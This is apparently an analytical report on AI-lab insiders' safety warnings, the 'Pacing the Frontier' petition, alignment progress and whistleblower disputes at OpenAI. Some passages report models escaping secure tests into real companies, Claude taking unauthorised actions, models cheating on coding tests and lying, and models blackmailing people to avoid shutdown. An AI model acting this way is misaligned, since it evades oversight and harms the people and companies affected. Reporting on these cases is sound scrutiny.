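Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and some people will deliberately train agents to do harm. He expects such agents to go beyond what their operators intended, and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. Defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and to stop rogue agents as they act. He described a "narrow window" for using the best available models to make critical systems more secure.

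The point about the narrow window is convincing, but it supports using existing models more than it supports building smarter ones. The argument for smarter ones assumes that somebody else will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does. If every lab slowed down together, attackers would also improve more slowly, and defenders would need less capability. So the argument from defence is partly a claim about a race, and it depends on the assumption that rivals won't stop.

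He also argued that alignment research has usually advanced alongside AI in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was a safety technique that also made the first AI assistants possible, and nobody could monitor chains of thought until reasoning models produced them. A lab that stopped improving its models might therefore stop making safety discoveries. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't show that safety discoveries come faster than new dangers.

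Neither argument persuaded OpenAI's chief scientist that labs should go as fast as they can. He called the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. Yet he directs OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes it is the only way to remain at the frontier. He wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but considers this less urgent. He also stressed that he wasn't saying researchers collectively should greatly accelerate AI research.

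Pachocki concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had a shared set of safety standards. He wanted those standards to eventually become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them. He also wanted governments to make coordination on AI a top priority.

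The sentence about "maximum speed" is an extraordinary one for a company to publish about itself, but a lab could go at nine-tenths of maximum speed, or at full speed for a few more months, without contradicting it. Pachocki promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling "as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when that is. Nolan reports that two days after the essay, the company told journalists it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, which Pachocki must have known when he wrote the essay.

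Critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favors established firms, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That suspicion is reasonable about talk of godlike machines, but it fits Pachocki's essay badly, because it would worry investors in a company preparing to go public to read that its main method of checking its products is failing.

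### Hubinger and Marks reply to Coxon

Evan Hubinger, a leader of Anthropic's alignment research, publicly confirmed Coxon's account of what his colleagues feared, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to do so.

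Hubinger's figure of 10% is a forecast, and readers can learn little from it about the inside of Anthropic. Nolan notes that machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 also gave a typical estimate of 10% for extinction or something similarly bad when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Those researchers hadn't seen any 2026 models. Hubinger may have excellent reasons for his estimate, but someone without his access could have reached a similar one.

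Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan is a report, which makes it much more useful than a guess. He works on the problem such a plan would address, so he would know if one existed, and Anthropic could refute him by producing it. Instead, the company referred journalists to his posts. His judgment of whether Anthropic is "on track" is part observation and part guess, because he can see how fast the research is going but not how much time remains.

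Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety research teams, wrote his own thread in a personal capacity. He agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. Apart from that timing, nearly everything he wrote was a report rather than his own opinion.

He wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". An anonymous survey of staff could test this. If true, it counts against the idea that the fear comes from junior people who see only part of the work. It wouldn't show that the senior people are right, because Anthropic's founders started the company over this worry and probably promoted others who shared it.

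Marks also said that developers continue building AI because of commercial incentives and because they believe less careful rivals would otherwise abuse the technology or build it less safely. Anthropic's leaders usually give only the second reason. By citing commercial incentives too, Marks, a serving employee, made a mild claim about developers' priorities, but he didn't describe any decision in which those incentives had outweighed safety.

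He wrote that developers can't program AI systems to behave as they would like and have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He called severe misbehaviour frequent, based on recent public incidents in which models from more than one developer hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies, although nobody had asked them to. He said that "insofar as there is a plan", it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment that they can align their successors better than people can align today's systems. Hubinger had written that there was no plan. The two probably agree on the facts but disagree about whether this hope counts as a plan.

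Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The three are not independent witnesses. Hubinger wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted under the username evhub, for colleagues at Anthropic, and in it he thanked both Benton and Marks for discussing the document with him. So by September 2026 they had been talking about the problem together for most of a year.

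In that document Hubinger said he thought most existing models were "pretty well aligned". He compared what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would each want after ideal reflection, and said he would probably choose Claude, though it was close. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* says that after replying to Coxon he clarified that he considered today's models low risk and feared future ones that had repeatedly improved themselves. His odds of extinction are therefore about those future systems.

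Axios called these warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". That criticism is fair for the forecasts, but other claims can be checked. A rival could show that it has a method for robustly aligning its models, if it has one, and Anthropic's staff could say whether their bosses are really the most frightened people at the company.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

Marks wrote that many people at AI companies desperately want to slow down to work out how to build AI more safely, and he pointed to a statement he had signed in July. In Pacing the Frontier (2026), employees of rival companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools, some technical and some for governance, that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

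The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They wanted governments to make a slowdown possible, but left open whether and when one should happen. The statement doesn't specify the tools for doing this. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the labs want a neutral party to verify that a slowdown is happening and hold every company to the same rules. Some of the experts she cites suggest an arrangement like nuclear arms control.

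The reasoning behind the request is that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody knows how much that would speed up progress, but according to the request there is "a real risk" that capabilities accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Every company and country is also under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no means of slowing down together.

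The signatories made a claim about the current race and a technical claim about the near future. They did not mention the size of safety teams or launches that came before tests, so the statement is not evidence that labs underfund safety.

Much of the press got the request wrong, though Nolan reported it correctly. ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, said that top staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI so that safety could catch up. MediaPost's *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) described it in nearly the same words and added a concern about advertising. Washenko's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026) was closer, since governance tools might well include regulation. However, the statement doesn't propose any rule that companies would have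 to follow.

Some signatories do want a slowdown, so the mistake is understandable. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, collects what several of them wrote. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the world must coordinate to slow down to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks people may soon want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder to find.

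But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee signed despite opposing any halt, and promised to fight a permanent one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought having the option was "obviously good". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. The statement contains the only opinion that all the signatories certainly share, but the headlines gave Gao's opinion instead.

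### Who signed

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition had 1,134 signatures from AI staff on 28 July, the day it was published, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The total passed 1,171 and then 1,224 the next day, and had exceeded 1,300 by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Most people therefore signed within hours of publication, which suggests that they did so more because they already agreed with the petition than because it was popular. However, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only the week before, and many may have signed because it shocked them.

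Some of the industry's most senior people signed, including Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google. Jan Leike and John Schulman, who both left OpenAI in 2024 but gave different reasons for leaving, also signed. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026).

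Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, counted the names early on and compared them with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

About 4% of the three workforces had signed, and Anthropic supplied half of the names. The other 96% include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on prominent people, so those who didn't sign weren't necessarily opposed. Signing took little courage for Anthropic employees, because they were agreeing with their chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI said it believed that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace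 it. According to thezvi, xAI was the only leading lab conspicuously missing.

Because so many leaders approved of the statement, it is better evidence of what they believe than of dissent. Companies that compete for staff, customers and chips all had senior people willing to say that competition keeps them from slowing down, which supports the race claim more than any single resignation does. A sceptic could reply that a company loses nothing by endorsing a slowdown that depends on Washington and Beijing. Schulman seems to have seen this problem, because his comment said he wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

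Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause extinction, thought the statement was still "softpedaling". The signatories had opened by saying that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would talk about how much it might improve the commute. He also complained that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes escape from tests, while many signatories would mean machines that replace humanity.

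Thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous and thought this was deliberate, since a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less important signatories. He was probably right about the tactics, but we learn less about what each signatory thinks from a sentence that 1,300 people can sign.

Anthropic soon went further than the statement. By the start of September, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during testing, the company said it wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. In July its leaders had asked for help developing such a mechanism.

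### More hopeful insiders

Leike's name on the statement may surprise readers of *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), where he wrote in January that he was the most optimistic about alignment he had ever been. He had resigned from OpenAI over its priorities, so it would be hard to accuse him of habitually reassuring people.

Leike had been worried a year earlier, when labs were greatly expanding their use of reinforcement learning and the early results were bad. One Claude model often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of the models he discussed would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about these concerns, but by January he thought it hadn't aged well.

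Leike's main evidence came from automated auditing. One AI system puts the model in a situation such as working as a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI system then judges the model's behaviour. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Leike stressed that fairly simple fixes had worked. Anthropic added some training data aimed at the kind of misbehaviour seen in the blackmail experiments, and from September 2025 the rate of that misbehaviour in its tests fell to practically zero.

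He anticipated the objection that models had merely learned to recognise tests. Anthropic had found and removed training data that made one model more suspicious of being tested. The model was then less suspicious and better behaved, so he concluded that test awareness explained only a small part of the improvement. He added that he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

Leike called the measure "very imperfect", and events since January have exposed one of its flaws, which is that an auditor can only test situations that a person or an AI system thinks of. Claude was among the models that took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests in 2026, which is presumably what Marks meant by severe misbehaviour. The improvement Leike described can still be real, but it didn't extend as far as the near-zero rate might have led people to hope.

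He wrote that once people can no longer understand much of what a model does, improving it will be like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 trying to supervise models on difficult tasks without clear right answers, but hadn't made much progress or found out why.

He is optimistic because he thinks people can avoid having to align a superintelligence themselves. He argued that they could instead carry out the superalignment team's old plan and build a trustworthy AI researcher to do it. Human researchers could check its work because it would be working in their own field, and it could then align a superintelligence, if that is possible. He thought such a system was close. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would rather lose 10–25% of their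 staff than their AI assistants.

Marks and Pachocki are both counting on versions of the same plan. A reader commenting under Leike's essay raised a serious problem with that plan. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model, or of a few similar models, do most of the research, they will tend to make the same mistakes and miss them when they check. Those mistakes would also be spread across thousands of small judgements about what to test and which results look interesting, so people couldn't simply inspect the risky part.

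Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who had criticised xAI, wrote in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable. He considered it the most important good news that this had continued even though models were arguably already too capable for people to supervise reliably. He thought this was possible because models showed no very significant signs of scheming or colluding with one another, so developers could use some models to monitor others. He warned that if such signs appeared, even measuring alignment would become hard.

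Barak nonetheless thought that alignment wasn't improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. Models were still dishonest at times and earned rewards without doing the task, and determined attackers could still manipulate them. He rejected the idea that models were already aligned well enough for people to hand them the rest of the alignment work. AI could help with the many rounds of experiments needed, but companies would meanwhile use it for increasingly risky purposes, including research on making it more capable.

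Even the hopeful insiders don't claim safety has caught up. Leike believes a good method is close, but he thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun and that the remaining danger is running out of time to apply the method. Barak expects a long programme of ordinary engineering and considers society unready for what is coming. In March he called that unreadiness perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he rejected a pause as unfeasible and doubted that governments would use the time well. Four months later he signed "Pacing the Frontier" too.

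## What has kept insiders from speaking, and what protects them?

Signing "Pacing the Frontier" carried little risk for most employees, because their chief executives agreed with it. Employees who say their own company is cutting corners take a bigger risk. Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to cancel shares that departing critics had already earned. The company dropped that threat, and California has since passed a law protecting some AI staff who report grave dangers to officials or managers. But the best-known dispute since then, over three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, is largely about contact with outside experts, which the California law doesn't cover.

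### OpenAI's exit contracts

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company. It goes further than a confidentiality agreement, which protects only secrets, because it bars even criticism based entirely on public information, such as newspaper reports.

The journalist Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreements in Vox in May 2024. OpenAI paid staff partly in units that worked much like shares and entitled them to some of the company's future profits. When people left, OpenAI gave them a general release to sign, waiving legal claims against the company. The exit papers also contained a promise never to criticise OpenAI and barred them from revealing that they had made it.

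Departing employees had a strong reason to sign the release. If they didn't sign within 60 days, the terms let OpenAI cancel their units, including vested ones, which were pay for work they had already done.

OpenAI's documents also let it exclude people from sales of its units. The units didn't trade on a stock exchange, so employees could normally sell them only at sales the company organised. People who left might therefore keep all their units but be unable to sell them.

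Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he resigned in April 2024. He expected to lose profit participation units worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated at around 85% of his family's net worth. The next month, OpenAI said it would let people in his position keep their units.

After Piper's first article, Altman said OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested units and never would. He said the clause should not have been in any company document and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then published papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel vested units. He may still have been telling the truth, since chief executives sign many things they haven't read closely. But these were the founding papers of the company that held the employees' units, so the power was more than a careless addition to a personnel form.

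OpenAI never cancelled any units, but that is also a weaker defence than it sounds, because a threat can work without being carried out. Most people would rather sign than risk most of their savings to find out whether a company is bluffing.

Later that month OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing non-disparagement promises, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. These mutual promises are probably most common among senior people who negotiated their departures, so some of those who know most may still be bound.

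The contracts did not stop everyone from speaking, since Leike posted his thread before OpenAI withdrew the terms. Even without those terms, staff have ordinary reasons for caution, because they owe the company confidentiality and lose their unvested shares if they leave.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this on the forum LessWrong in July 2024, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that he knew of such agreements and that signers had to keep them secret. McCandlish said Anthropic had included the clause in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He conceded that this conflicted with the company's mission and said Anthropic was removing the terms. He said anyone who had signed could disclose it, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the clause against people who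 raised safety concerns.

Anthropic's practice, as McCandlish described it, was much milder, at least for people offered severance, because those who turned it down kept everything they had already earned. But the secrecy was similar, and both companies explained themselves only after someone else had made the matter public.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. Only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at a frontier lab. The four signatories then employed at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Hinton and Bengio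 endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It would set up a way for current and former employees to raise concerns anonymously with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
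3. It would support a culture of open criticism, letting people raise concerns with the same bodies or with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had just conceded the first principle, at least for most former employees. The others went further, because confidentiality was by then the main legal obstacle for OpenAI's former staff. AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work. The signatories wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public.

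Some insiders thought ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. In 2024, a researcher who thought a company was about to train a system it couldn't control might have had no violation to report, unlike an engineer who sees a factory illegally dumping solvent in a river.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. Employees and managers will often disagree about whether a channel has failed or just given an answer the employee disliked, and a published secret can't be taken back. The signatories tried to limit this danger by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as adequate.

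OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Platformer complained that the signatories called the company reckless without offering many details. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence that safety lags capabilities, since it describes no skipped test or under-resourced team. But the letter is much more persuasive as a call for protection, because the signatories' confidentiality agreements may have covered the missing details. Bennett and Hudgins, reporting for the American broadcaster PBS, presented it as both a warning about undue risk and a call for protection.

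### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. An SEC rule covered their case. It forbids stopping anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the commission, and specifically forbids using a confidentiality agreement to do so.

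The complainants alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule by requiring staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. They said the agreements also made staff give up the rewards that the SEC pays to whistleblowers whose tips lead to large penalties, and that the promise not to disparage OpenAI contained no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

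If the complainants described the agreements correctly, they had a serious point, because a contract can break the rule even if nobody enforces it. But the SEC exists to protect investors, so its rule would help a researcher whose company had misled shareholders about the safety of its models, but not if the company had told them the truth about taking a terrible risk.

### The law in late 2026

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting certain dangers, and from making contracts or policies that prevent such reports.

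| Question | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Who can report? | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| To whom? | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or a colleague of the protected kind who has authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| About what? | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules on frontier AI |
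| How sure must they be? | They need reasonable cause to believe it |

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few things, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

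Most of the complaints insiders have made publicly would not meet this threshold. "Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence" is too general to count as a specific danger, and "My team can't get enough chips" doesn't describe one by itself. Coxon, as a pretraining researcher, probably wouldn't have been a protected employee, however serious his report.

The other route, reporting a breach of the law, may prove more useful. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company launched a model without finishing the tests its framework promised, an employee could report that without proving that anyone was likely to die. This covers some priority claims fairly well. But the law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because an employee can't report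 a company for breaching its framework by skipping tests the framework never promised.

Large developers also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to senior officers and directors each quarter. If an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that a protected report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This demanding standard helps employees because companies hold most of the documents.

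None of this obliges a manager to agree with the person making the report. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), an article on a letter to Altman from twenty House Democrats, describes a case that closely fits the priority claim. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from *The New York Times* and complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter. If the account is right, the two employees reported the problem internally, as whistleblower policies recommend, and it made no difference.

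Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Employees couldn't sign these rights away, and those who won a retaliation claim could get their jobs back with double back pay. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. As introduced, it covered reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the employee's own managers, so it wouldn't protect someone who went to an independent safety organisation.

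The European Union offers more protection in one respect. Its whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of EU law inside their company or to the authorities, and those who go public if earlier reports brought no proper response or if they have reasonable grounds to think the public is in imminent danger. From 2 August 2026, this protection extends to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A researcher in Dublin or Paris who saw a company skip that work would then have a breach to report. A researcher in San Francisco, where much of the AI work happens, probably couldn't rely on European law to get a job back.

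### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on monitorability, which is how far people can tell what a model is doing or planning, and had taken part in OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had co-led its work on safety cases.

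Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) retells *The Wall Street Journal*'s account of what led to the firings. In September, a news article described OpenAI's Astra model as using a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Constantin adds that the investigators found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Greenblatt.

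OpenAI had some reason to be nervous. A few weeks earlier, according to Free Press Journal, the authorities had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. Safety researchers had also been asking for tighter security for years, as Saunders did in the Senate. But a justified investigation can still reach the wrong conclusion about the people being investigated.

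OpenAI has never published a detailed charge. It said a thorough investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

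Even the subject of the alleged leak is uncertain. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, whereas the *Journal*'s account concerned the design of its models. Either could be a real secret. Infrastructure details might help a thief and tell an outside safety researcher very little, but the researcher would care a great deal about how visible a model's reasoning is.

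Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source of the September article and said it had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. They then responded separately for each person, because the accusations were different.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator the company brought in to examine the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time", and he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

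Korbak was assigned to talk to METR, but that alone doesn't clear him, because it didn't entitle him to tell METR everything. His better defence is that the rules were still changing. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still working them out. Dated copies of the policies would do much to show who is right. The explanation OpenAI gave Forlini doesn't mention METR, so outsiders have only Korbak's account of what the company told him.

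Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. So he did share documents with outsiders, and the dispute is over what they contained and who had the authority to decide they were safe to share. His managers could confirm or deny that he checked with them. If they approved the particular documents, it is hard to see how he deserved dismissal. If they knew only that he was talking to people at other companies, OpenAI could reasonably say that he had made a decision that wasn't his to make.

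Wang's answer concerned an executive's email, not outside experts. She had been given permission to access it for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access. Her requests and her report to the executive should have left records, so her account would be easy to disprove if it were false. If it is true and complete, dismissing her over the incident was harsh.

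The letter's account may be incomplete, since OpenAI spoke of several violations and has described none of them. Constantin notes that the three have since said they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. The letter also doesn't discuss Signal or disappearing messages. Many people who work on security use disappearing messages out of habit, and people with something to hide use them too. The setting also erases messages that might have cleared the three.

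Balesni wrote on X that he believes OpenAI dismissed the three because they put safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, ABC News reports. The timing gives this some support, because they had been pressing the company to keep its models' reasoning visible just as that was becoming harder. But their opinions alone can't have been the reason. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published nearly the same opinion about monitoring in September, and the three quote him approvingly in their letter. By their count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier". If the company was punishing them for anything besides breaking its rules, it was more likely for helping outsiders put pressure on it than for their concerns about safety.

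The researchers said the dismissals were "chilling those who remain at OpenAI". This could be true even if OpenAI was right about every violation. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong will tend to avoid anything resembling it, including legitimate work with outside experts. So the letter's most practical request was for OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its pledge to give outside evaluators access. OpenAI could do both without admitting that it had treated anyone unfairly.

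### Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information: Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* repeats a description of Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, whose attempt to remove Altman had failed five months earlier.

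In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures AGI would require. He said he had checked it for anything sensitive before sharing it with three outside researchers for comments, and that this was normal at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, a timescale he said it had already discussed in public.

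He thought the real reason was a memo he had written about security, according to thezvi's summary of the interview in *OpenAI #8*. In it he argued that OpenAI's defences were far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, which annoyed the company's leaders and earned him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned again. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

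In both Aschenbrenner's case and the 2026 one, OpenAI alleged a leak, and the researchers replied that they had removed anything sensitive and followed the norms of the time. In both cases they had also been pressing senior people about a danger. But Aschenbrenner thought the company guarded its secrets too loosely, while Korbak, Wang and Balesni wanted it to work more openly with outside experts, so OpenAI was not simply getting rid of people who held one particular view. It may dislike employees who take their concerns over their managers' heads, or it may apply its rules on information strictly to everyone. Four or five dismissals in two and a half years are too few to tell.

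### Would the protections have covered them?

In each case, OpenAI complained about the conduct that American law protects least. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote after the 2026 dismissals that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Nolan quotes him as adding that disclosures to outside safety organisations "probably shouldn't be" protected either, though he reserved judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

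There is a good argument for his view. Anybody can call themselves a safety organisation, and a company can't keep a secret if each employee may choose which outsiders hear it. The argument against it is expertise. If a model's reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, a specialist at METR or Redwood may see at once why that matters, while a lawyer in the attorney general's office may need months of explanation. The "Right to Warn" signatories proposed a compromise, in which employees could go to an independent organisation with the right expertise if they protected trade secrets. That might have covered Balesni's edited documents and Aschenbrenner's brainstorming paper. Companies could adopt the proposal without waiting for Congress.

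The researchers' actions inside OpenAI are more promising legally. Balesni was discussing monitorability with board members and executives, and SB 53 protects reports to people with authority over an employee. If he told them of a specific danger on the scale the law requires, and that contributed to his dismissal, he might have a claim even though his contacts outside the company were unprotected. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him for those contacts anyway. But a general concern that models are becoming harder to monitor may not be specific enough, and the letter doesn't say that he reported anything unlawful.

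Korbak's position looks weaker, because his dispute concerns messages to METR, an outside body. Wang's looks weakest based on what is public, since opening an email by mistake isn't a report. She could still have a case if she had made a protected report and OpenAI used the email as a pretext, but no such report appears in the letter.

SB 53 was not yet in force when OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024. If it had been, his memo to the board might have been a protected report, provided that stolen models could lead to a catastrophe of the kind the law defines. OpenAI would have attributed the firing to the document he sent to outsiders, and he would have attributed it to the memo, a dispute much like the one in the later case. Deciding between them requires knowing why managers acted as they did, which neither a company's statement nor a dismissed employee's letter can establish.

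In their letter of 29 October, led by Greg Casar of Texas, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to answer 11 groups of questions by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. It would also help to know what happened to employees who broke the same rules without pressing the company about safety. OpenAI's account would be much more believable if it dismissed them too, and Balesni's would be if it only gave them a warning.

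## What did the companies change, and did they keep their promises?

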